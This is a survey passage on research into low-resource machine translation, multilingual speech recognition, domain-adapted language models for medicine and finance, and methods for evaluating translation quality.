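The explanations added nothing to the examples for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this gain to vocabulary rather than grammar. The explanations mention some Kalamang words that the examples lack, and the share of test words that appeared anywhere in the prompt predicted the scores well. This is plausible, since even a bare word list scored higher than the explanations. But the correlation does not rule out that the explanations also helped.

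Another of their results supports grammatical analysis more than their conclusion does. Each example in the book has a gloss, which breaks the words into morphemes and labels each one. The gloss of "sor=at" is "fish=OBJ", because "sor" means fish and "=at" marks it as the object. Gemini scored 26.6 translating into Kalamang when given the examples as plain sentence pairs, and 33.7 when given the glosses too, almost as much as with the whole book. The glosses made no difference when it translated into English. A gloss is grammatical analysis, but it is tied to a particular sentence, whereas the reader of an explanation has to work out where it applies.

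The researchers repeated the main comparison with Nepali and Guarani, which the model already knew to some extent. Nepali scores barely changed, whatever the prompt contained. For translation from English into Guarani, putting a whole grammar book in the prompt lowered the model's score from 26.6, with no materials, to 22.2.

Aycock and colleagues also tried two tasks that are closer to what a grammar describes: telling a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words out of order, and writing glosses. For these tasks they added a summary of the language's general features, such as its usual word order, from a database compiled by linguists. The model did best with both the summary and the examples. Compared with the examples alone, this combination improved recognition of real sentences by up to 3 percentage points and raised the share of correctly glossed morphemes from 45.4 to 46.1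 per cent. The book's own explanations did not help with either task. Grammatical information can therefore help with grammatical tasks, but the gains were small, and the glossing test had only 447 words.

### Dictionaries and the analysis of words

Some months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had reported much larger gains for eight endangered or low-resource languages. In their method, a program called a morphological analyser first splits each word into its stem and grammatical features, and a dictionary supplies a translation of each stem. GPT-4 then uses this word-by-word analysis, along with the grammar book or a summary of it, to write the translation. GPT-4's average BLEU score rose from 0.5 without any help to 10.5, which is still low.

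Most of this improvement came from the dictionary. GPT-4 scored 8.2 with dictionary entries alone, and the analyser and the grammar together added 2.3 points. The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because in both the model depended mainly on word meanings.

However, the remaining 2.3 points can matter a great deal to a reader. Given only the stems of one sentence in Gitksan, an Indigenous language of Canada, GPT-4 translated it as "Did the moose shoot the grouse?" When the analyser's output also showed that the subject of the verb was "you", GPT-4 wrote "What did you shoot over there, a grouse or a moose?", which is nearly right.

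Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) object in *Back to School* that the method cannot extend to thousands of languages because they lack morphological analysers. Zhang and colleagues answer that trained linguists can build an analyser from a grammar book. This would give linguists work, but a funder would have to pay for it separately for each language.

The method also did badly on Wolof, the one language in the study that GPT-4 could already translate a little. GPT-4 scored 13.5 with three sample translations in the prompt and 8.1 with the full method. Some of the Wolof test sentences may have been in GPT-4's training data, but the result resembles the one for Guarani. Reference materials seem to help most when the model can't already translate the language at all.

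One of the paper's authors, who knew no Manchu, followed the same procedure by hand for 35 Manchu sentences, with a two-hour limit, and scored 20.3. GPT-4 scored 9.1. The materials evidently contained useful information that GPT-4 did not extract, so explanations that produce no measurable gain for a model may still help other readers.

### Later tests on stronger models

If the models of 2024 were simply poor readers of grammars, better ones should gain more. The results since then point both ways.

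In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate Manchu, adding reference materials to the prompt one at a time. A dictionary raised its BLEU score from 3.1 to 7.6. Adding ten translated sentences similar to the one being translated raised it to 8.8. Ten random translated sentences hardly helped, and grammar excerpts matched to the features of each sentence hardly helped either. To check whether GPT-4o was relying on Manchu it had already seen, they repeated the experiment with the letters enciphered, and concluded that most of its performance came from the prompt.

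The study does not clearly separate dictionary from grammar, though. The dictionary listed suffixes with their meanings, and the program that looked words up had to account for how Manchu attaches them. The prompt therefore contained some grammar even without the excerpts.

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use such materials. The model translated from and into other languages with a dictionary, example sentences and grammar passages in its prompt, and received a reward based on chrF. The team then tested it on Kalamang, which was not part of the training. With all three materials in the prompt, it scored 34.6 when translating into Kalamang. The team also trained versions that each lacked one of the materials. These scored 26.3 without the dictionary, 27.3 without the example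 sentences and 33.2 without the grammar passages.

Grammar ranked last again, but the test was unlikely to show much benefit from it. Each prompt contained only two passages from the grammar book, which a program had picked because they shared strings of letters with the sentence. A rule about relative clauses may share no such strings with the sentence it explains.

*Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that grammar helps. The study used Xibe, a relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers. In one condition, the model received dictionary entries and a plain list of the grammar rules relevant to the sentence. In another, it received the same rules as a phrase-by-phrase guide to the sentence, with blanks to fill in with translations. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the six models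 tested. Another language model scored how much of the meaning each translation kept, from 0 to 100.

| Material in the prompt | Xibe | Chintang |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 55.7 | 37.5 |
| Entries and a list of rules | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| Entries and a step-by-step guide | 63.3 | 65.1 |

The plain list helped this model on all four of the study's measures in both languages. Smaller models gained on some measures and lost on others. This is the opposite of the pattern for English, where parses helped less as models improved, probably because the models had already learned the grammar. No model has learned Chintang from its training text, and better models are better at following written rules.

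A serious limitation of the guide is that it relies on hand-made parses, which a new sentence doesn't have. It came from collections in which people had parsed every sentence, including the test sentences. When Pei and colleagues trained four of the smaller models to produce the analysis themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong. For example, one trained model followed the steps in order but translated a Xibe sentence meaning "Cover ears while stealing a bell" as "He is robbing small bells at the ear."

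Length may be part of the difficulty. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) describes models translating between invented languages with the complete grammar in the prompt. Their accuracy fell markedly as the grammars and sentences grew. The most common errors were in vocabulary, such as recalling the wrong word, making one up or leaving one untranslated. Even a model that can apply each rule on its own could therefore have trouble looking things up in a 500-page book.

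A grammar can also be used to make training data. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash take a translated sentence from a grammar book, replace one word with another from the dictionary, and adjust the result according to rules extracted from the book. They fine-tuned the same model on the new sentences and compared it with a version trained only on the book's real ones. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation into English.

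| Training or prompt | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no materials | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Sections of the grammar in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Trained on real sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Trained on synthetic sentences, average | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Trained on synthetic sentences, best | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

Each of the best results is the highest of 32 variants, and on average the method helped only with Kalamang. Because all 32 variants used the grammar in some form, the gains could come from the new words in the sentences rather than from the rules.

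GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model than those of 2024, scored only 12.0 on Kalamang without materials. Despite general progress in models, it still had not learned the language, even though Visser's grammar is freely available online. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 with a whole grammar book, so it is unknown how well those models can read one.

### General models and dedicated translation systems

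A team that wants to translate a small language can also start from a model built only for translation. The best-known is Meta's NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), which covers 200 languages. For a language outside the 200, the model is useful only if the team can train it further.

Ravikumar and colleagues had the translation model NLLB treat Kalamang as if it were Indonesian, and Mandan as if it were Dakota. NLLB scored below all three general models they tested on Kalamang, Mandan and Tuatschin, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland. On Tuatschin, it scored 12.2, while the general models scored between 19.6 and 22.6.

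Aycock and colleagues trained NLLB on the 1,200 or so example sentences from the Kalamang grammar, which took an hour on a single graphics processor. NLLB then scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, level with Gemini 1.5 Flash given the whole book. It scored lower than Gemini when translating into English, at 28.6 against 34.4. A small dedicated system can therefore match a general one at writing the new language if there are a thousand sentence pairs to train it on. But the general model can also use a word list or a textbook, and it already writes good English.

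A general model can help train a small dedicated one. In a 2025 study of Manchu, Pei and colleagues prompted a general model to translate Manchu sentences that had no translations. They added the results to the training data of a small dedicated model, which did substantially better than one trained on real translations alone.

### Speech recognition for 1,600 languages

In speech recognition, the general approach has recently extended to far more languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that had never had a speech recogniser. Meta trained the largest version, which has 7 billion parameters, first on about 4.3 million hours of untranscribed recordings and then on a much smaller amount of transcribed speech. The team reports substantially better results than earlier multilingual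 systems, especially for the languages with the least data.

Speakers of a language outside the 1,600 can add it themselves by supplying a few transcribed recordings. The model uses these as examples when it transcribes a new recording, and needs no further training. Keren and colleagues describe the quality as reasonable, but lower than a fully trained system's.

This result strongly supports Sutton's side on model design, since one general model serves languages with very different sounds and grammars. But the data took a great deal of human work. Meta commissioned recordings in several hundred languages, aiming for ten hours from ten native speakers in each, and its partners paid the speakers. Linguists checked a few files for every language. The most common serious fault that reviewers found in the transcripts was text that did not match the recording.

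In another check, speakers listened to samples in 206 languages to confirm that each was labeled correctly, and they found wrong labels in 20 of the languages. Collecting more data from the same source would have repeated these mistakes.

### When one word carries a sentence

IBM's 1984 speech recogniser chose from a list of 5,000 words. Relying on a fixed list of words is a common design choice and a sensible one for English, but it fails for the polysynthetic languages that Opitz and colleagues mention, in which a single word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Arapaho, a language of the United States: "Ne'nih'ii'tonouneihit nehe' heneecee", or "That's when this buffalo bull was used." The last two words mean "this buffalo bull", and the first expresses the rest of the sentence.

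SENĆOŦEN is a polysynthetic language of southern Vancouver Island. In *Supporting SENĆOŦEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), 57 per cent of the words in the test set never occurred in the training data. A recogniser that could only choose from known words would have got all of these wrong. The study's system was built on large multilingual speech models, with extra training data from a speech synthesiser. It got 19.3 per cent of all words wrong, but only 5.1 per cent of characters. After the researchers set aside trivial errors with one accent mark, it got 26.5 per cent of the unseen words wrong.

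The gap between the two error rates exposes the same assumption in the scoring. Suppose a recogniser gets each character wrong with probability c, independently of the others. The share of words of length L with at least one error is then:

1 − (1 − c)^L

If a speech recogniser gets 5 per cent of letters wrong, and the errors are independent, it will get 23 per cent of five-letter words wrong and 64 per cent of twenty-letter words. Real errors cluster, so the true figures are lower, but a language with long words will still have a higher word error rate than one with short words, even if the recogniser gets the same share of letters wrong in both.

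The effect also occurs outside polysynthetic languages. Bambara, spoken in West Africa, has many compounds, and *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) gives the example of "yeremahoroya", meaning sovereignty. An earlier Meta system wrote it as "yerema horoya", which any reader would understand but which counted as two wrong words under the standard measure.

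A linguist could have predicted these failures before anyone trained a system, which is a real advantage, although an engineer who counted the unseen words in a new recording would have found the main problem too. The remedy is also general, because a system that builds its output from characters needs no description of how SENĆOŦEN forms words. In Mandan, another polysynthetic language, Ravikumar and colleagues' method of replacing one word in a sentence did worse than training on real sentences in 27 of 32 variants. Their Mandan dictionary was also by far the smallest of the three, with 459 entries, so the structure of the language may not be the only cause.

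### Who made the materials

Aycock and colleagues advise people who collect data for translation to concentrate on sentence pairs instead of grammatical description. For most of these languages, following that advice would change what linguists produce more than it would remove the need for them. The linguist Visser produced the Kalamang grammar, dictionary and example sentences through years of fieldwork. The sentences that helped Gemini were in the book because Visser had recorded, transcribed, divided into morphemes and translated them, usually to illustrate a rule, so an engineer who uses only the sentences still relies on that work.

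This evidence only partly supports the specialists' case for grammar. The models mostly used word meanings and translated sentences, which bilingual speakers can supply without training in linguistics. Similarly, speakers paid by Meta supplied recordings and many of the transcripts. But Meta accepted only languages with an established writing system, preferably one described in a dictionary or a grammar. If a language has never had a writing system, someone must first work out which sounds distinguish words and how to write them.

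## Language systems for medicine, law and finance

A program that reads hospital notes or contracts may need knowledge of hospitals or contracts as well as of language. Here "domain" means the subject of the text rather than language itself. Before models could learn a subject from text, programmers had to write that knowledge down.

### A schema for hospital records

In *Isolating Domain Dependencies in Natural Language Interfaces* (1983), Grishman, Hirschman and Friedman described two programs that shared one English parser. One turned hospital discharge summaries into tables, and the other answered questions about a database. The researchers tried to put everything specific to medicine into a separate "domain information schema", so that they could move to a new subject by replacing the schema and keeping the grammar.

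The schema listed classes of words, such as patients, body parts, tests and signs of illness, and the ways these classes could combine. This resolved ambiguities that grammar alone could not. In "the visit to the emergency room prior to admission", the last three words could grammatically describe the visit or the emergency room. The schema allowed such a phrase to describe a medical action, such as a visit, but not an institution, so the parser rejected the wrong reading. The schema also let the program interpret "injection" as inflammation in "throat injection" and as a shot in "penicillin injection". Because the schema recorded that each biopsy belongs to one patient, the program could work out that "How many biopsies did patient X and patient Y have?" requires two numbers.

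When the group tried the question-answering program on student transcripts, they found that some of its medical assumptions were outside the schema. The program had trouble with semesters as units of time and with phrases that imply a calculation, such as "grade point average". In general, the patterns caused problems more often by being too strict, as Harpy's grammar was, than by lacking medical facts.

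Grishman and colleagues also saw that a program could discover part of the schema. One such program had grouped words that appeared in similar positions, such as subjects of the same verb, and found the common members of the main word classes in radiology reports. Language models now learn from similar evidence.

### BloombergGPT

The most common way to add a field's knowledge today is further pretraining, in which the developer continues a general model's next-word training on text from the field. The developer doesn't list any classes, but a model trained on enough clinical notes can learn what "throat injection" means from the surrounding words.

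Bloomberg, a financial data company, trained a model from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe a model with 50 billion parameters and a collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. They argue that finance needs its own model because of its complexity and terminology. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training Bloomberg's model at $2.67 million.

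Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4. The table below also includes BLOOM, an older general model with 176 billion parameters. The last column gives the score of the best small model trained only for the task in that row. Scores are F1, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

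| Task | BLOOM | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in financial news and posts | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Commodity headlines | 76.5 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Names in financial agreements | 55.6 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions about company reports | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

BloombergGPT beat a general model more than three times its size on all four tasks, so training on financial text probably helped. But GPT-4 beat it on three of them without special training in finance. The comparison does not show why GPT-4 did better, since the models differ in much more than their training text.

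The row on names allows a cleaner comparison. The small model there, a simple statistical program that labels words in order, scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements and 17.2 after training on a general collection. Its design was the same both times, so the whole difference came from the labelled text.

### Medical models against their own base models

Many developers of medical models reported that further pretraining helped. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) suspected that unfair comparisons explained much of the reported improvement. Some developers had compared their model with an unrelated one, and many had used the same prompt for every model.

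Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with the general models they were built from. For each model and task, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the best. They counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant. On questions of medical knowledge, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12 per cent of comparisons, tied 49 per cent and lost 38 per cent. On questions about clinical notes, they won 8 of 30 comparisons and lost 17.

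Some of the medical models' losses came from badly formatted answers. When the researchers forced the models to answer with one of the permitted letters, losses on knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 35 to 15 per cent. But wins rose only from 9 to 17 per cent, so formatting does not explain why the medical models so seldom won. After fine-tuning on each task, the medical models gained an average of 1.6 per cent on knowledge questions and showed no significant improvement on clinical notes.

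A likely reason is that many of the medical models were trained on published research articles. The general models' training data may already have included the same articles. The articles also differ greatly from clinical notes, which contain jargon and frequent grammatical errors.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer medical models compare better with their base models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models and ranked them by win rate, an average of how often each beats the others. They accepted answers in several formats because medical models in particular tended to ignore formatting instructions. On tasks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, compared with 0.461 for its general-purpose base model. For another medical model, AntAngelMed, the paper's text reports a gain of 0.035 over the base model, but figures in one table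 imply a gain of only 0.002.

General models still scored highest. On the checkable tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 0.663, while the best medical model, Baichuan M3, reached 0.598, just below its base model's 0.603. Baichuan M3 beat its base model on open-ended tasks, by 0.568 to 0.516, but two versions of GPT-5 did better than both. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for small models. Medical training improved two of them by about 17 and 20 per cent, but Qwen3-8B had the highest average without any medical training.

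Further pretraining also helps in languages other than English. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a classifier selected 7.3 million medical documents from a German web collection. Training on these documents and merging the result with the original model raised average exam scores by 6.7 and 6.2 points for two models with about 7 billion parameters, and by 3.0 points for a stronger model with 24 billion.

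But the benefit does not always shrink with model size. The same group's later paper, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), cites work by Malaquias Junior and others on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. Specialised models beat general ones at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and their advantage in computation grew with size. The Portuguese study measured how well the models predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, which is weak evidence of whether they could review a contract.

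A specialised model can also sound expert before its answers are reliable. Doll and colleagues tested eight models at 18 points during their training on German medical text, using another model to grade the free-text answers. Those grades reached 90 per cent of their total improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam scores took 3.5 billion. Only six models could be compared directly, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). But factual accuracy kept improving after clarity and helpfulness had levelled off, so a hospital that judged a model by how its answers read might stop training too early.

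The strongest recent case for a specialist model comes from training on text that general models could not have read. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained models on 80 billion tokens of patient records from NYU Langone Health, mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. The tasks included predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. After fine-tuning, their one-billion-parameter model beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times larger, with an AUROC 3.6 to 6.8 per cent higher. For the readmission task, AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who returned than to a random patient who did not. Before fine-tuning, both kinds of model did badly on four of the five tasks. The advantage came from the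 hospital's records and recorded outcomes, and the abstract mentions no schema or ontology.

### Ontologies and textbook headings

An ontology lists a field's concepts and the relations between them, for instance that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. A program looks up the concepts mentioned in a text and adds the matching entries to the language model's input. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) tested whether the content of these entries matters by replacing them with random ones. Across 12 datasets, the matching entries worked no better than the random ones, so any improvement must have come from something other than their content, as with the trivial graphs that did as well as parses. The models tested were older, so the result may not hold for a current model that is given the entries as plain text.

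Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Structure-aware Domain Knowledge Injection for Large Language Models*, used a looser kind of structure, the way textbooks divide a subject into chapters and sections. One language model gave each passage a title, and another arranged the titles into a hierarchy. In ordinary further pretraining, a model learns to predict each passage by itself. Here it learned to predict the passage given its place in the hierarchy:

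P(passage | chapter, section, title)

Fine-tuning followed, with practice questions whose answers included an explanation that traced the relevant headings. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on English medical questions:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Practice questions | 44.5 |
| Textbooks, then practice questions | 46.3 |
| Textbooks with headings, then practice questions | 46.5 |
| Textbooks with headings, then questions with explanations | 50.0 |

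Adding the headings during pretraining raised accuracy by 0.2 points, or about three of the 1,273 test questions. The plain textbooks had already added 1.8 points, and the largest gain, about 3.5 points, came with the explanations, which a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, had written. The table has no result for textbooks without headings followed by questions with explanations, so the effect of the structure cannot be separated from the effect of the larger model's explanations.

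The same problem affects the paper's main claim, that the method matches ordinary training with 5 per cent of the text. Liu and colleagues fitted curves to their results, where r is the share of the full 25.5 billion tokens and 100 is the improvement from ordinary training on all of it:

Ordinary: 100 + 13.3 × ln r − 0.04 × (ln r)²

Structured: 133 + 7.63 × ln r − 1.11 × (ln r)²

At r = 0.05, the structured method comes to 100 and the ordinary method to 60, so the smaller collection would have produced more than half of the improvement without any structure. The collection favoured long documents such as textbooks, which may be better teaching material than most medical web pages. The remaining 40 includes the effects of the explanations and extra practice questions.

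Two further tests give some evidence that the headings help. Removing one level of the hierarchy lowered accuracy from 49.1 to between 47.9 and 48.5, and removing chapters lowered it most. Generating practice questions from random passages, instead of by following the hierarchy, lowered accuracy to 47.1. But the differences in the first test are small for a test of this size, and the second again seems to mix the effect of the hierarchy with that of the explanations.

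### Separating structure from relevant text

When a medical model outperforms its base model, the cause could be the medical text, more training of any kind, or practice on questions like those in the test. Training a second copy of the base model on the same amount of unfiltered text shows how much the medical content contributes. Doll and colleagues made this comparison for their German models and report that it confirmed the benefit of medical text.

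Testing whether the field's structure helps requires keeping the text the same and changing only the structure. For Liu and colleagues' method, that would mean giving each passage the headings of another passage, so that a paragraph on cholesterol appeared under "Fractures". If accuracy stayed the same, the hierarchy would not be contributing to it. The study of random knowledge applied this kind of control to knowledge injection and found that the correct knowledge did no better than random knowledge. The studies above include no comparable test of the newest medical models, so those models' gains are evidence that relevant text and training help, but the contribution of structure is unknown.

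### Instructions and retrieved documents

A team can also leave the model unchanged and add instructions, worked examples, or documents that a search program retrieves for each question to the prompt. The team can then update the knowledge by changing a document, whereas *FinGPT* points out that BloombergGPT would need expensive retraining as markets change.

In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 answered questions about company accounts, such as how fast profits had grown, more accurately when told to reason step by step than when asked directly. Its score rose from 68.8 to 78.0 per cent, although the instruction contained no knowledge of finance. A small model trained for the task scored 68.9 per cent, and human experts 91.2. When the task was to find names in agreements, 20 worked examples raised GPT-4's score from 36.1 to 56.7, perhaps because they showed what the annotators counted as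 a name.

Retrieval did less well in Liu and colleagues' medical tests. Given the three most similar textbook passages for each question, Llama 2 7B scored 38.1 on the English questions. Changing the number and length of the passages did not help. A version trained to handle irrelevant passages reached 43.6, still below the 44.5 from practice questions alone. Liu and colleagues explain that the questions describe particular patients while the textbooks state general facts, so a search for similar wording finds the wrong passages. Llama 2 7B was also weak at reading comprehension by current standards, and a stronger model might ignore the irrelevant passages.

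### Cost, speed and auditability

A specialised system may be worth having even if a general one is more accurate. Doll and colleagues say strict data-protection rules make it impractical for German hospitals to send notes to an outside company's model. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers may only be able to afford a small one. Further pretraining raised Doll and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter model from 59.1 to 65.3 on German medical exams, about halfway to the 71.9 scored by an unadapted model three times its size, but the adapted models became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

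Running a model privately can cost more than using a commercial one. Warner and colleagues estimated the cost of each query, pricing their own processors at $2 an hour. The best open general model, GLM-4.7, cost more per query than the most economical commercial models because it wrote over 2,700 tokens, while GPT-5.2 wrote fewer than 500. Baichuan M3 was noticeably cheaper to run than its base model because its reasoning was shorter, so specialised training can save money without making the model smaller. The one-billion-parameter hospital model should save far more, since the computation for each token grows roughly with the number of parameters.

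In *Position*, Wasi (2026) argues that large general models are fundamentally unsuited to the high risks of biomedicine. *PRISM-Consult* (2025) proposes a panel of small, auditable models for different hospital services, because cardiology and psychiatry differ in vocabulary and in how quickly staff must decide. The panel needs a reliable way to send each case to the right model. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) would keep the general model as a coordinator that draws on specialist models and clinicians.

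Small size and specialised training do not by themselves make a model auditable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) lists the lack of explanations from BloombergGPT, a model built for finance, as a risk for regulatory compliance. An auditor using the 1983 schema, by contrast, could find the missing pattern that had made the parser reject a reading.

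Explicit rules may therefore be most useful for checking a general model's output. Venkatasubramanian and Chakraborty (2024) argue in *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* that chemical engineering, unlike language, has conservation laws and first principles to build in, and that mistakes there can be dangerous. Their claim that language models cannot reason has not held up, but their distinction between the two fields is useful. Some rules in medicine and finance have no exceptions. For example, a balance sheet must balance, and a biopsy belongs to one patient. A short program can test a model's answer against such a rule, and an accountant or doctor can read and correct the rule.

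## Who defines the task and judges the result

A hospital can use a rule such as "each biopsy belongs to one patient" to catch wrong answers from any kind of model. Language has few rules this firm. A translation can be wrong in its tone, its dialect or one small word, and somebody has to decide which of these errors count before anyone can measure how often a system makes them.

A model may not need built-in linguistic knowledge, but its builders still need some to define success. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so the text alone doesn't determine how to judge one. A team with a careless standard may choose the worse of two systems, or train a good one towards the wrong goal, and it won't see the mistake in its own scores. If this argument is right, changing the judges should change which system ranks best, and people who know what to look for should find faults that an ordinary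 score doesn't show.

### When professional translators judged again

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate translations from the 2020 WMT contest. For each of two language pairs, the professionals judged ten sets of translations without being told which two or three were by human translators.

In the main method, called MQM, a professional reads the whole document, marks each error and gives it a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor awkward phrases therefore gets 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 penalty points. A punctuation error can also be major if it changes the meaning, as when the comma is missing from "Let's eat, grandma".

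The table shows how four groups of judges ranked some of the Chinese-to-English translations.

| Translation | WMT crowd workers | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The WMT crowd workers had put a human translation last of the nine they rated. They had worked under poor conditions, though. They compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original, and after quality checks the contest had less than one rating per passage. The two middle columns are a fairer test of expertise because both groups used the same scale. The crowd workers still ranked the second human translation seventh, and their averages for all ten lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so their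 order meant little. (The professionals had one remaining advantage, since three of them rated each passage.)

The study is somewhat circular because it uses the professionals' ranking to conclude that the crowd workers were wrong. But two separate groups of professionals, using different methods, produced almost the same order, which makes their ranking more credible.

Expertise doesn't explain all of the difference between the rankings, because the WMT judges for English to German included both researchers and translators, and their ranking still agreed poorly with MQM. Linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as freely as possible, and the WMT judges ranked the result last. The professionals ranked it third, behind only the other two human translations. The study's own crowd workers ranked it fifth, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues think crowd workers are biased towards literal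 translations that are easy to rate. Making judges mark each error helps, since they have to point to something wrong.

Most automatic measures also matched the MQM ranking better than the original human ratings did, so by 2021 such measures could replace poor human judges, but not good ones.

### A missing "not"

Automatic measures had faults that no average score would show. *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021), which Opitz and colleagues cite on reversed negation, also found that most measures penalised reversed sentiment too lightly.

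*Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) describes an Arabic tweet about a terrorist attack that Twitter translated as "If he had blown himself up in your country, God would forgive him", when the writer had said that God would not forgive. METEOR, which compares a translation's words with those of a human reference, gave this version 0.92 and a correct one 0.93. The scores are close because METEOR relies mostly on shared words, and the faulty version contains 12 of the reference's 13 words.

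A tester can look for such faults with pairs of translations, one correct and one with the negation reversed. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a German collection of 26,803 such pairs. A program made the wrong versions by adding or deleting "nicht" (not), swapping "kein" (no) and "ein" (a), or adding or deleting the prefix "un-". Whoever wrote the program had to know that German marks negation in all three ways, which is real knowledge of grammar but little enough to fit in a small table. A tester who thought only of "nicht" would have missed "kein Problem" becoming "ein Problem".

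### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this kind of testing into a general procedure called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, many of them linguistic, such as handling negation. The columns are three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and a directional test changes it in a way that should shift the answer in a known direction.

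For a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, the row for negation might look like this (the examples are made up):

| Type of test | Input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food was not good." | Negative |
| Invariance | Change "was not" to "wasn't" | Same label |
| Directional | Add "I would not go back." | No more positive than before |

Software then turns each pattern into many test cases. With 20 nouns and 30 words of praise, "The [noun] was not [adjective]" gives 600 sentences. A program that reacts mainly to the word "good" could fail nearly all 600 and still do well on a typical collection of reviews, because few reviews contain "not good".

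In one study, the team responsible for a commercial program of this kind used CheckList to find new faults in it, although they had already tested it extensively. In another, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many faults. The second study didn't test the linguistic categories separately from the software and the three types of test, so it can't show how much the categories contributed. But it suggests that once somebody has put a linguist's categories in a grid, engineers can use them without a linguist's help.

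### What the evaluations of 2025 and 2026 changed

By 2025 developers were training translation systems directly on the scores of automatic judges, which made the choice of judge matter even more. In WMT's 2025 contest, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Its developers had used a trained metric and a language model's judgements as the reward in training. Kocmi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall when people judged the translations. The table gives human scores out of 100 for three languages in which the automatic ranking had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

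| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 78.5 |

Kocmi and colleagues note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of Egyptian Arabic. The usual automatic measures would probably miss this because their input doesn't specify which language the translation should be in. An Egyptian reader could have caught it without any training in linguistics.

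Human translations also did less well in the 2025 contest than in the 2021 study, where professionals had ranked all of them above every machine translation. They reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Some of this may reflect the judges' tastes. Hiring people does not guarantee a usable standard. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, even the human translation scored below 10, and the four judges hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.17).

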